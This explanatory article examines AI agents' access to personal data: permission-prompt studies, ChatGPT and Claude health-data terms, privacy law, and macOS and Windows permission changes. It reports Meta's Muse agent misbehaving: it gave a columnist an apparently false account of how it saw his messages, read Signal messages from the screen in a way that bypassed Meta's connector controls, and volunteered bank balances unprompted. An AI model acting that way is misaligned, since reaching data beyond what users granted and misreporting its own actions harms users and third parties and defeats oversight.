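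Yan compared three designs, each with one group of participants. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10, including all those that overreached, to the participant. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

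The table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when a prompt appeared. In the last column, only people who had chosen "ask" for that kind of action saw the prompt.

| Overreaching action | Asked about every action | Model screened actions first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
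| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach, 40%, compared with 54% in the group with a screening model and 60% in the group that saw every prompt. Only the difference between 40% and 60% remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

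The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they were asked about. For private information, "never" would have blocked both unnecessary reads without interfering with any task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. When they set the rule, they couldn't have known that no task would need their messages, and "never" would have stopped one that did.

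The people who saw the most prompts, 18 each, blocked the most overreach, which complicates the argument about fatigue. But the three designs differed in more than the number of prompts. The study also took only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for people to form a habit of approving everything, so it can't show what happens after a month of prompts.

Yan's study does show that a clear prompt may not be enough. About a third of the people who saw every prompt let the assistant read private messages or bank transactions that their tasks didn't require. Some may not have minded, since Yan counted anything beyond the task as overreach, even something few people would object to, such as a call to confirm a flight. The data was also imaginary, so approving a request carried no real risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so users' confidence is a poor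 guide to how well a design protects them.

### Better timing and clearer choices

Designers can respond to fatigue by asking less often and at better moments. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends that, where possible, apps use data right after the user does something related to it. An app might then not need a separate prompt for data it mostly uses this way, but it would ask separately for permission to use data in the background.

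There is fairly good evidence that context helps people decide. In the study by Wijesekera and colleagues, when participants were happy for an app to have data, the reason in 71% of cases was that the app needed it to do its job. People can make that judgement only if they know what the app is doing. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% said they checked a request more carefully when it was unexpected, which is a reason to save prompts for unusual requests.

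The timing of confirmation within a task may also matter. Salerno and colleagues cite a study of 48 participants, who preferred to confirm an agent's work during a task rather than only at the end. Their preference does not show whether they caught more mistakes that way. For personal data, a check at the end would often come too late, because the agent would already have read the records or sent the message.

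Wording can also mislead people. Early Android put the permission to make phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". In a survey by Felt and colleagues, nearly as many people thought this permission let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. The researchers suspected that people based their answers on the heading and ignored the smaller text below it.

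The case for fewer prompts is weaker if the aim is protection rather than convenience. Yan's screening model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and still referred every overreaching action to the user. People who used it spent less time on permissions (an average of 120 seconds, compared with 142), but they were no better at refusing overreach. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) aims to predict users' decisions with software, which could remove more prompts but would also take more decisions away from users.

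Privacy International objects to removing too much of the friction that developers want to eliminate, arguing that this friction consists of the user's consent, involvement and knowledge of what the assistant is doing. It wants assistants to have minimal, momentary access to data, with no "accept all" screen. Frequent prompts could provide this, but they would bring back the problem of fatigue. Narrower rules might work better. Yan suggests that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to one person, the system could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. The user would then be deciding about a case they had already seen.

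### Grok Bot's Allow buttons

Grok Bot is a service from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) whose agents run on cloud computers. When it launched in August 2026, eWEEK's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) described it as a way to do work inside workplace apps. On October 22 the company announced that Grok Bot could also use apps on the user's phone. *Grok Bot Can Now Use Your iPhone's Apps, but Not iMessage Yet* (Blake, 2026) reports that the announcement showed six apps, including Calendar, Contacts and Messages, each with its own Allow button and a few words about what it did.

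xAI's *Grok Bot for Mobile*, the product's documentation as of November 11, describes how access works. A user can tap Allow in settings ahead of time, and the phone then asks for its own permission. Otherwise, a card appears in the chat the first time the agent needs an app, and the agent waits up to five minutes for an answer. It can reach the phone's apps only while Grok Bot is open on the phone, which rules out reading the calendar overnight.

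The design does well at letting users choose what to share. They can allow access to the calendar but not to contacts, and can have the agent set a timer without sharing either. iPhone users can also give it limited access to contacts. Users can revoke access in the phone's settings, although this doesn't remove anything the agent has already put in a conversation.

How well it informs people is less clear. The October announcement described calendar access as "See your day and add events". The November documentation says that the agent can also change and delete events. The announcement also mentioned adding contacts, but the documentation says the agent only reads them. The product may have changed in those three weeks. But someone who tapped Allow because of the October description could now have an agent that can delete their appointments.

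Tapping Allow gives the agent access to a specific app without limiting that access to a specific task. After that, if a feature called Auto Review is on, it checks each use of the phone's apps and can stop to ask the user. If it is off, the agent uses those apps without asking. The documentation describes an "Ask every time" setting for phone apps, but only as a limit that a team's administrator can impose. The same rules apply whether the agent is unlocking a door or turning on a lamp.

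Suppose a user gives Grok Bot access to their calendar so it can tell them when their haircut is. They know it can read their calendar, and they are free to refuse. A month later they ask it to tell people they can't make Thursday, and it reads the entry "oncology follow-up". They had agreed to calendar access in general, without thinking of that entry or of a message to their manager.

Asking the user again before the agent reads Thursday's events might not help much. The user would probably say yes, because the agent has to read the calendar to find another time. The prompt also couldn't warn them that an event title contains the word "oncology" unless a program had already read the title. A prompt before the message goes out could show the user its exact text, but by then the agent has read the entry.

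## What may be done with data after it is read

An operating system's permission usually controls whether a program may read a record, not what happens to the copy afterwards. What a company does with its copy depends on its own promises, the app store's rules and the law.

### The path of one heart-rate reading

Suppose a smartwatch records a pulse of 118 at 3:12 on a Tuesday morning and saves it in Apple's health store, which the user has connected to ChatGPT. Based on OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (November 2026), the reading could travel as follows.

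1. The phone keeps the reading in its health store. The ChatGPT app can read it only if the user has allowed access to heart rate.
2. The app copies the reading to OpenAI's servers. Turning off the phone's permission stops further copying but doesn't delete this copy.
3. The user asks ChatGPT why they are so tired. The reading becomes part of the text the model reads, and the model replies that their pulse rose to 118 early on Tuesday morning. That sentence is now in the chat history.
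4. The user answers that they have been lying awake worrying about work. If memory is on, ChatGPT may save a note for future conversations, such as "sleeps badly because of work stress".
5. A month later, the user asks for help with an email requesting more time on a project. The model may read the note and mention the poor sleep in the draft.

The phone's technical control ends at step 2. After that, OpenAI decides what its systems do with the reading, and the user has to rely on what OpenAI says it does. The information also changes form, from a number to a sentence and then to a claim about the user's state of mind that no sensor measured. OpenAI doesn't create memories directly from synced data, but it can create them from conversations that use the data.

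Other designs keep data on the device, so the company never receives it and can't store it or train on it. According to Apple's *Turn Siri's access to your Health app data on or off*, Siri can answer a health request this way. But if Siri doesn't recognize that the request is about health data, any health information the user includes in it goes to Apple's servers. Requests made on the same phone can also fall under another company's terms. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations* explains that if users link a ChatGPT account, its existing data settings apply, and OpenAI may save the conversations and use them to improve its services.

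Users can rarely verify what a company does with its copy of their data. The philosopher Carissa Véliz made this point in the Wired article *The Age of the All-Access AI Agent Is Here* (2025) and called AI and tech companies "very promiscuous with data".

### The app stores' rules

Apple's rules on health data still apply after an app has read it. Developers may not use HealthKit data for advertising or sell it to advertising platforms, data brokers or information resellers. They may pass it to a third party only if the user expressly agrees and the third party also provides a health or fitness service, though Apple allows sharing for medical research with consent. Google Play's policy sets similar limits on Health Connect data, and also bars apps from using it to decide whether to lend someone money.

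These are contract terms, which Apple can enforce by rejecting an app or removing it from the store, but it can't watch what a developer's servers do. Apple's *Health App & Privacy* advises people to review an app's own privacy policy before giving it access.

Apple's rules are also hard to apply to a general-purpose agent. An app may use HealthKit only for health or fitness, and must make that use clear in its marketing and on screen. An agent that explains a racing pulse is plainly using the data for health, but the same agent might also use it to draft an email to a manager, which doesn't qualify. The rule on third parties is unclear too. In an OpenAI example, ChatGPT sends a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. A running partner doesn't provide a fitness service in any ordinary sense. Apple presumably had companies in mind, and people are free to tell friends their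 own heart rate, but when an agent sends the message, it's debatable whether the user or the app has disclosed the data.

### The gap in US health privacy law

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to most doctors, hospitals and health insurers, and to companies that handle data for them. It doesn't apply to a company merely because it has someone's medical records. If a patient has a hospital send test results to ChatGPT, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's.

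An earlier help page, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, stated that HIPAA does not apply to consumer health products of this kind. OpenAI doesn't offer the consumer service under a Business Associate Agreement, the contract in which a company accepts HIPAA duties toward a hospital or insurer. It sells separate clinical products that support HIPAA compliance, and Anthropic has "HIPAA-ready" products for health care organizations. Whether HIPAA protects a test result may therefore depend on whether the doctor or the patient gave it to the AI.

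When OpenAI launched its health service, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, criticized the lack of regulatory oversight of how companies use health data, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?*

Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, so breaking a privacy promise can be illegal. Washington and Nevada have laws on consumer health data, and OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* includes information that those laws require. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* covers residents of Washington and states with similar laws, who may have the right to have their data deleted or to withdraw consent.

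*Law proposed to ban AI companies from selling your health data* (Lovejoy, 2026) reports on another US proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic already promise not to sell users' data, so a ban would make their promise a legal duty. A ban on sales alone wouldn't stop a company from training on health data or keeping it in an agent's memory.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. This principle is called purpose limitation. To judge whether a new use is compatible, an organization considers how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Health data gets extra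 protection, and companies often need explicit consent to use it.

Suppose a user gave an agent access to their heart rate data to find out why they were tired. Comparing this month's readings with last month's serves that purpose. Training a future model on the readings is much further from that purpose, and the data is sensitive, so the company would probably need separate consent. Using the readings in an email to the user's manager is harder to classify, because the user did ask for help with the email.

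A company could try to avoid the problem by stating a broad purpose, such as "personalizing your experience", which would cover almost anything an assistant does. In a 2013 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. But an agent is useful partly because nobody has to list its tasks in advance, so a purpose narrow enough to satisfy the authorities might rule out tasks that users want.

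So far, few people who connect records to ChatGPT can rely on this principle. OpenAI offers the current health service only in the United States, and the earlier one was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

### How ChatGPT's terms changed during 2026

OpenAI changed its promises about connected health data twice in ten months.

| | January 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
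|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use the data | Only in a separate Health space | In any chat | In any chat |
| Memories from health conversations | Stay in the Health space | Can shape other chats | Can shape other chats |
| Training on conversations that use the data | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Depends on the user's settings |
| Default permission | Automatic use within the Health space | Ask first | "Allow low-risk actions" |

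In its January announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI promised that health information and memories would "never flow back into your non-Health chats". Under those terms, the note about poor sleep could not have ended up in the email to the manager.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the end of this separation in July. Among people with access to the Health space, more than 70% of health-related conversations had taken place outside it. OpenAI concluded that moving to a separate space was unnecessary, since someone planning meals may not want to switch screens for ChatGPT to remember an allergy. People didn't use the space much, but that doesn't show that they wanted their medical records available everywhere. Some may have stayed outside it because their question had nothing to do with their records.

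In July, OpenAI still promised not to train on any conversation that used connected data. By November 19, it had narrowed that promise to the synced data itself. OpenAI may now train on conversations that refer to the data, and on content derived from it, if the user's settings allow this. In the example, it could train on the reply that mentioned the reading of 118, but not on the stored reading itself.

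Users can stop OpenAI from training its models on their data by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* reported that this setting was on by default for ordinary users when OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and argued that training should require users to opt in.

In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected health data. By November, it followed the user's general plugin setting, which is initially "Allow low-risk actions". That option comes after "Allow read actions" in the list, so it appears to let ChatGPT read health data without asking. OpenAI has added safeguards for sharing health information, including checks that any action that could disclose it matches the user's request.

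OpenAI kept some of the old separation. Chats from the January version remain in a project whose memories don't affect other chats, and users can set up a similar project themselves. But someone who had read only the July terms would be wrong about training by November, so their consent might no longer be well informed. In its privacy notice, OpenAI says only that it "may" send an email or notification about important changes.

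### Claude's terms

In January 2026, Anthropic announced that US subscribers could connect Apple Health and Health Connect to Claude, and stated that it does not use people's health data to train models. The scope of this promise is unclear. According to Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?*, training excludes "raw content from connectors" but may include data copied directly into a conversation. If Claude quotes a pulse of 118 in a reply, this general rule might allow Anthropic to train on it, although the January promise probably rules that out.

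Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user hasn't agreed to training. Its health data policy allows it to use health data "in an aggregated form" to develop, test and improve its services. A promise not to train on health data therefore doesn't rule out using it for product development.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a five-year retention period for conversations if the user allows training on them. For users who don't, the period is 30 days, according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*. Users could easily miss that feedback is an exception to the 30-day period. If someone taps thumbs-up on an answer about their palpitations, Anthropic may store the whole conversation for up to five years, though without the raw data from connectors. It separates feedback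 from the user ID before using it.

Claude may keep some records more separate than ChatGPT does. HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, reported that data connected through HealthEx, a medical records service, does not enter Claude's long-term memory. If this exclusion also covers what Claude learns in conversation, it would block step 4 of the heart-rate example. The report was about HealthEx, so it may not apply to data from Apple Health or Health Connect.

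Connecting an assistant to another service can also put the user's data under another company's terms. NiaHealth, a health company with a connector for ChatGPT and Claude, warns customers that its privacy policy and security controls no longer apply once either assistant receives their data. ThePrint reported that, under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, Claude can also send a user's inputs and Claude's outputs to a connected service, which then handles them under the service's own policy. The connection can stay active until the user switches it off.

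### What deletion leaves behind

If a user disconnects Apple Health from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Health details mentioned in a chat, such as Tuesday's pulse, stay in the chat history until the user deletes that conversation, and the user has to check separately for any memory based on them. When a parent turns off the health feature on a teenager's account, OpenAI also deletes the synced data, but the existing chats remain.

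Memories are especially easy to overlook. Someone searching their saved memories for "heart rate" would miss "sleeps badly because of work stress", even though that note came from a conversation about their pulse. The note may also be out of date, or have been wrong from the start. OpenAI lets people delete memories, turn memory off or use a temporary chat that creates none, but someone who turns memory off has to explain an allergy again in every new conversation. A provider could instead record which data each memory came from and offer to delete the memory when the user disconnects that source. OpenAI's help page does not describe such a feature.

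Training is even harder to reverse. Deleting a Claude chat keeps it out of later training, according to BGR, but doesn't change a model that Anthropic has already trained on it. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* says the company may reuse training material for newer models. A model is unlikely to repeat one person's pulse, so the more realistic concern is that the user can no longer withdraw the data.

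### People who never agreed

Most of these promises and settings are for users, but the data describes other people too. OpenAI invites users to add their family's medical history, so a mother's breast cancer may end up in her son's health profile. OpenAI recommends a separate account or project for exploring someone else's health information, but family history is less useful when it is kept apart from the user's own records.

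In Wired's article, Véliz objected to agents' access to contacts, emails and calendars on much the same grounds as Rivera, the Georgia Tech researcher.

1. Contacts, messages and calendar entries contain other people's data as well as the user's.
2. The user cannot consent on those people's behalf.
3. Many of them have not consented, and some would refuse.
4. Therefore the user's consent, even if it is genuine and informed, is not enough to justify the agent's access.

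Speaking as someone in a user's contacts, Véliz said that "they're accessing my data too, and I don't want them to".

One reply is that people have always shared this kind of information. They pass on phone numbers, secretaries read their employers' letters, and anyone who sends a letter accepts that the recipient might show it to someone else. Email services also scan every message for spam, which they could not do if every correspondent had to agree first.

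Consent can't be the only justification for reading other people's data. In Europe, the GDPR allows organizations to use personal data on several other grounds, and it doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, such as keeping an address book. But that exemption doesn't cover a company that processes the address book for its owner.

Véliz's conclusion still holds, but it is weaker than it first appears, because the access may be acceptable for some other reason even if the user's consent is insufficient on its own. In the Thursday example, the sister who offered a lift would expect the user to act on her message, and probably wouldn't mind if a secretary or an agent did so. She has much less reason to expect a company to keep her message for five years or train a model on it.

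Scale also weakens the comparison with a secretary, who usually works for one employer or a few. An AI provider may hold data from millions of people, and the sister could appear in the contacts and messages of dozens of them. A provider that combined these records could learn more about her than any one of her friends knows, which a secretary couldn't do. This possibility doesn't show that any provider combines records in this way.

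Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes a hypothetical agent that needs its user's Social Security number while the user is in a meeting. The agent calls the user's mother because it has learned that she knows the number and tends to answer. A human secretary might make the same call, but the mother never agreed to let the agent store a profile of her that includes what she knows and how quickly she answers the phone.

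The history of shared address books is a much stronger argument for using other people's data for the task at hand than for keeping or reusing it. A provider could therefore leave other people's details out of memory and training unless those people agree.

At present, those people have to protect themselves. Under Anthropic's notice, people who don't use Claude may ask to see or delete their data or object to its use, depending on where they live. The GDPR gives Anthropic one month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. Anthropic may ask for proof of identity and may decline a request if it has a lawful reason. The sister would first have to find out that the user had pasted her message into a chat and allowed training, and she cannot change the training setting herself.

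## When one permission covers almost everything

Blanket access is a single permission that opens most of a device's data or controls, so it overrides the separate permissions for each data store. macOS has two such permissions. Backup tools and software for people with disabilities have long depended on them, and desktop agents now request them too.

### Full Disk Access and device control

macOS usually makes an app get permission for each protected place. Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* explains how users can choose which apps may open their Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. Full Disk Access overrides those choices. An app that has it can read the user's files, mail, messages and browsing history without another prompt, and it can change files as well as read them. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), it can't override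 the permissions attached to the files themselves, which normally stop one person on a shared Mac from opening another's documents.

Before macOS 27, a malicious program with Full Disk Access could even change the user's privacy settings, because the permission opened the database where the Mac stores them. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, by the Mac developer Tsai, quotes a post that praises Apple for moving the database to where Full Disk Access can't open it.

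The second permission is for controlling the computer. In macOS 27.2 it is a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access". *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes Apple's description, which includes the power to "view and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor your keyboard". An app with this permission can also record the screen and operate any other app. Refusing it the contacts permission would achieve very little, because it can open the Contacts app and read what appears there.

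Some software needs this much access. CrashPlan, a backup service, asks for Full Disk Access so it can copy personal folders and restore files to them. ESET's security software needs access to protected data to scan it, and warns users that their computer isn't fully protected until they grant it. Someone who controls a Mac by voice needs a program that can find and press buttons in every app. These programs touch a great deal of data, but unlike an agent, each has one job that the user knows in advance.

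Other apps ask for Full Disk Access because macOS has offered nothing narrower. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, notes that all but one of his apps use it. His spam filter needs the user's mail, but the permission also gives it access to their text messages and browser history. Adam Engst, who publishes the Apple newsletter TidBITS, has an app that shows which system settings have changed. The app only needs to read, but Engst has to ask for a permission that also covers writing (podfeet, 2026, *CCATP #844*).

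Users also grant Full Disk Access to fix problems with apps. The Eclectic Light Company says this is usually the simplest fix when an app has trouble with a folder, but warns that it can leave many apps with access they don't need.

### Why desktop agents ask for it

A desktop agent is useful partly because it can work in the apps a person already has. Muse, the Meta agent that gave Matt Robb's home address to a stranger, came to the Mac in September 2026. A TechCrunch report quoted in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) listed files, messages, calendar, notes and mail among the things it could work with. Some apps offer agents structured functions, which need less access than control of the screen, but many tasks involve apps without them.

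Like Muse, ChatGPT for Mac can handle private messages, using a plugin OpenAI added in August that reads, searches and sends texts. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports that the user approves each message before it goes out. That should let the user catch a message to the wrong person, but it probably won't stop the plugin from reading more texts than necessary.

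In *I'll Wait*, the blogger Gruber (2026) explains that people have to download Muse for Mac from the web because Apple's Mac App Store generally doesn't permit apps that do what it does. He won't install it on his Mac because he would never let a stranger use the computer, even for a minute with him watching, and he sees no reason to treat a robot differently. The comparison suits blanket access, but it would be weaker if he could let the stranger use one folder and lock the rest.

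Broad access also makes an ordinary bug in an agent more serious. Tsai quotes reports that the security researcher Patrick Wardle found a way for another program on the same Mac to redirect Muse's dictation to an attacker's server. The attacker could then capture what the user said and the login token for the user's Muse account.

Meta built its own finer controls. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promised that each person decides how much access the agent gets. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a system called Sentinel allows or blocks each action Muse proposes, or refers it to the user. Meta told Axios that people could grant read and write access separately and limit a permission to one task, service or period of time. Meta also wanted to avoid permission fatigue, so Muse asks mainly about sensitive actions.

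These controls are narrower than anything macOS 27.2 offers for mail or messages. But Meta's software enforces them, after the user has already granted Muse access in macOS. If Meta's controls fail, or Muse finds a route they don't cover, macOS won't stop it.

### The dispute over Jason Aten's messages

In late September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, posted screenshots in which Muse asked him about a conversation he was having in Apple's Messages app. Aten said he hadn't given Muse access to his messages. When he asked how it knew, Muse replied, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." It had no good answer when he asked how it had received the previews.

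Aten later said he had explicitly declined to connect Messages, but then found it enabled in Muse's settings. Meta disputed his account. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) summarizes the explanation from Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications. According to Stone, Muse can read the messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector, which is Muse's own link to the app. If Stone is right, Aten must have had both on, whether or not he remembered agreeing to them.

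The developer Manton Reece tested part of this on his own Mac. In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), he describes adding test code to his app Micro.blog, which, like Muse, runs outside the sandbox.

1. The code tried to open the Messages database directly. macOS blocked it, because the app didn't have Full Disk Access.
2. Reece then had his app try to control a second app that did have Full Disk Access, so that the second app would read the database for it. macOS displayed a prompt asking him to confirm, which he thinks Aten would have noticed.

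Reece was "pretty confident" Muse doesn't read the database without permission. He also thought Muse had made up its story about notifications. If so, the only explanation Aten got at the time was false. A language model can produce a plausible account of its behavior without drawing on any record of what it did, so Muse's answer is poor evidence for either side.

Reece's tests are convincing about the database, but an agent that can see the screen doesn't need it. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, November 2026) describes tests that Reuters ran with staff from Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On a Mac, it read them by combining the accessibility and screenshot tools, bypassing Meta's connector system. Encryption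 couldn't prevent this because it protects messages as they travel between devices, and Signal has to decrypt them to display them.

Muse might therefore have read Aten's conversation from his screen, without Full Disk Access and with the connector off. A screenshot would also capture any notification on the screen, so Muse's first explanation may have been more plausible than it seemed. But nobody has shown that this happened. The Reuters testers, two months later and in a different app, told Muse to read the messages, whereas Muse brought up Aten's conversation unprompted.

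Another Mac developer, Jeff Johnson, thinks Aten granted Full Disk Access and won't admit it. That's possible, since people do forget what they approve, but Johnson's post, as Tsai quotes it, gives no evidence. Heer found the story confusing because Aten hadn't described the circumstances clearly. At least four things remain unestablished:

- whether Muse had Full Disk Access on Aten's Mac, and if so when he gave it
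- how the Messages connector came to be on after he says he declined it
- whether Muse read the database, the screen or something else
- how much of his message history it copied to Meta's servers.

A log of what Muse opened might have settled most of this. Tsai complains that macOS gives users no way to see what an app has done with Full Disk Access, so Aten could only check the settings afterwards and question the agent.

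### What Meta's own staff reported

Reuters also reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse, many of them by Meta employees testing it. One employee was startled when the agent reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, and wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, and the Reuters tests confirmed that it could get Signal messages this way.

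Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the cases "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. He and the employee could both be right. Reuters found that Muse was relying on permissions from its initial set-up, when she may have consented to notifications without realizing that they would include her sister's messages.

An agent's remarks don't prove what it has read, as some of the other posts show. In a chat about fishing weather, Muse gave one employee balances for two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Reuters couldn't establish whether the figures belonged to another user or were invented. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said that built-in prompts push Muse to start conversations, and that it appeared to make up messages in response. That explanation fits Aten's case less well,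 because the conversation Muse asked him about was real.

### Apple's warning of October 2

Apple announced on October 2 that it would tighten Full Disk Access. Gruber (2026) quotes the notice at length in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*. Apple warned that some developers were exposing everything on people's Macs without their "full knowledge and understanding", and that more capable AI agents would greatly increase the risk. It added that an app with this access can also compromise the privacy of the people its user writes to. Users would be able to grant this access only "with very explicit user action". Apple did not name any company, but Heer and others took the notice as a response to Aten's story.

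Many developers disliked it. Apple said Full Disk Access exists for backup apps. Heer, who has given it to disk utilities, a drawing program and the Mac's Terminal, worried that Apple might restrict it to backup apps. Gruber hoped that experienced users could still accept "a sufficiently scary warning" and carry on as before.

### The macOS 27.3 beta

On November 16, Apple released macOS 27.3 beta 2 with the new controls. The table compares them with the controls in macOS 27.2.

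| What an app wants to do | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3 beta 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read protected files | Full Disk Access, all or nothing | Folders the user chooses, or everything |
| Control other apps | One switch for the whole Mac, shared with assistive software | Apps the user chooses, or everything, under "System & App Protection Override" |
| Assist people with disabilities | The same switch | A separate Accessibility setting, for which developers need Apple's approval |
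| Read files without being able to change them | Not available | Not available |

A user could, for example, let an agent control Mail but not Messages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, adds that users can make an app ask each time it needs access, and that an indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another.

Full Disk Access is still available, but it takes longer to grant. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes the steps.

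1. The user opens System Settings, clicks a plus sign and finds the app on the disk. Earlier versions of macOS usually put the app in the list already, with a switch beside it.
2. macOS offers a choice, with "Choose Folders" as the default button. To give the app everything, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections".
3. The user clicks a separate red OK button for each type of data the app could reach. Only then can they click "Turn On Full Disk Access".
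4. The user enters their password and confirms once more.
5. From then on, a red stop sign stays beside the app in the Files & Folders settings.

The separate confirmations show people what "full" includes, which a single switch didn't. Someone who wants an agent to sort their downloads may stop when they reach the button for messages. Others will probably click through the whole series, as many people do with prompts. The default button may matter more than the warnings because it makes the narrower choice easier.

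Paul wrote on November 18 that Apple had changed its operating system that week, but the change was in the beta. As of early December 2026, macOS 27.3 doesn't appear to have reached the public, so most Mac users still have the old switches. The new controls also apply only to new requests, so if a user has already given Muse full access, Muse will keep it after the update unless the user changes the setting.

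### Whether the new choices work in practice

Developers mainly complain that an app can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones it can access. A photo agent can't ask for the Pictures folder alone, so its developer has to write instructions for the user to follow in System Settings. Apple advises users who are unsure what to choose to contact the developer. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, doubts that developers will test every combination of folders a user might pick, or that users will understand what each one does. He would prefer that the app propose the combination it needs and the user approve it.

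This is a bigger problem for an agent than for most apps. An agent that can't tell which folders it has access to may report that a document doesn't exist when the user just didn't share it. Similarly, an agent refused access to HealthKit may report that there are no readings.

Tsai also wants a read-only option. He is more comfortable sharing data with an app that can't damage it, and as a developer he doesn't want to frighten users by asking for more access than he needs. Read-only access would suit an agent that answers questions about old documents, but it wouldn't keep their contents private. Tsai worries less about apps reading his data because he blocks most of his apps from using the network, but an agent whose model runs on a company's servers needs network access to work.

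Pogorelec reports that early testers complained about the menu bar indicator because they couldn't dismiss it. One found it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved, such as those that arrange windows. Still, if the employee surprised by the Signal reminder had been using a Mac, an indicator might have helped her.

Other reviewers were pleased. Gruber, who had feared that Apple would go too far, now thought the changes gave people more control over their Macs. Viticci, the editor of MacStories, argues in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (2026) that experts can still click through the warnings and give an agent access to everything, while other people can now limit it to certain folders. He thinks this could even help companies like Meta and OpenAI, because people who don't trust them might try their agents with limited access. That depends on the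 companies making agents that work properly with only a few folders.

Viticci partly sympathizes with the objection that Apple's own assistant gets easier treatment. Siri AI has capabilities comparable to Full Disk Access, but it doesn't go through the same prompts or appear in the same list. The red buttons also make competing agents look more dangerous by comparison. Apple could answer that Mac users already trust it with the contents of their computers, but that trust doesn't protect them from a mistake by Siri.

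The beta lets a user limit an agent to part of the Mac, but only by whole folder or whole app. If someone lets an agent control Calendar and Messages to cancel their Thursday plans, it can't operate Mail, but it can see "oncology follow-up" and every conversation in Messages. The user has to narrow both the folder and app settings. An agent confined to the Documents folder could still read a private chat if the user had let it bypass protections under System & App Protection Override. Apple warns that such an app can see every window, including those in the background.

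### Windows 11 and its six folders

Microsoft began by giving agents accounts separate from the user's. Windows Latest reported in December 2025 that a preview version of Windows 11 let an agent open the user's personal files only with consent. The consent covered six folders: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user could choose to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it.

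Users could therefore trust one agent with their files and refuse another, but they couldn't choose which folders to share. An agent that needed the Pictures folder to make a photo album also got Documents, where people tend to keep tax returns and medical letters. Asking every time would limit when the agent had access, but each approval would still cover all the folders.

Windows handled some other abilities separately, so a user could, for example, let an agent use File Explorer but not the System Settings app. The separate account also gave the agent less access at first than an app running as the user normally has, although the agent could still open any folder that the PC shared with all its users. Microsoft was testing these controls at the time and may have changed them since.

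### Screen and notification access on phones

Android's accessibility permission lets a program read the screen and operate other apps. This access is essential for a blind user's screen reader and very convenient for an agent. The user generally grants reading and control together, so an agent that only needs to press "confirm" in a taxi app can also read a banking app when it is open.

Google may extend this kind of access. Vargas (2026), in *Android's most powerful app permission*, reported in July that Android 17 might let trusted apps control what is on the screen while the phone is locked, with a clearer warning about the risks, though the feature was unfinished. It would suit an agent that works overnight, but people rarely watch a locked phone, so the owner would be less likely to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

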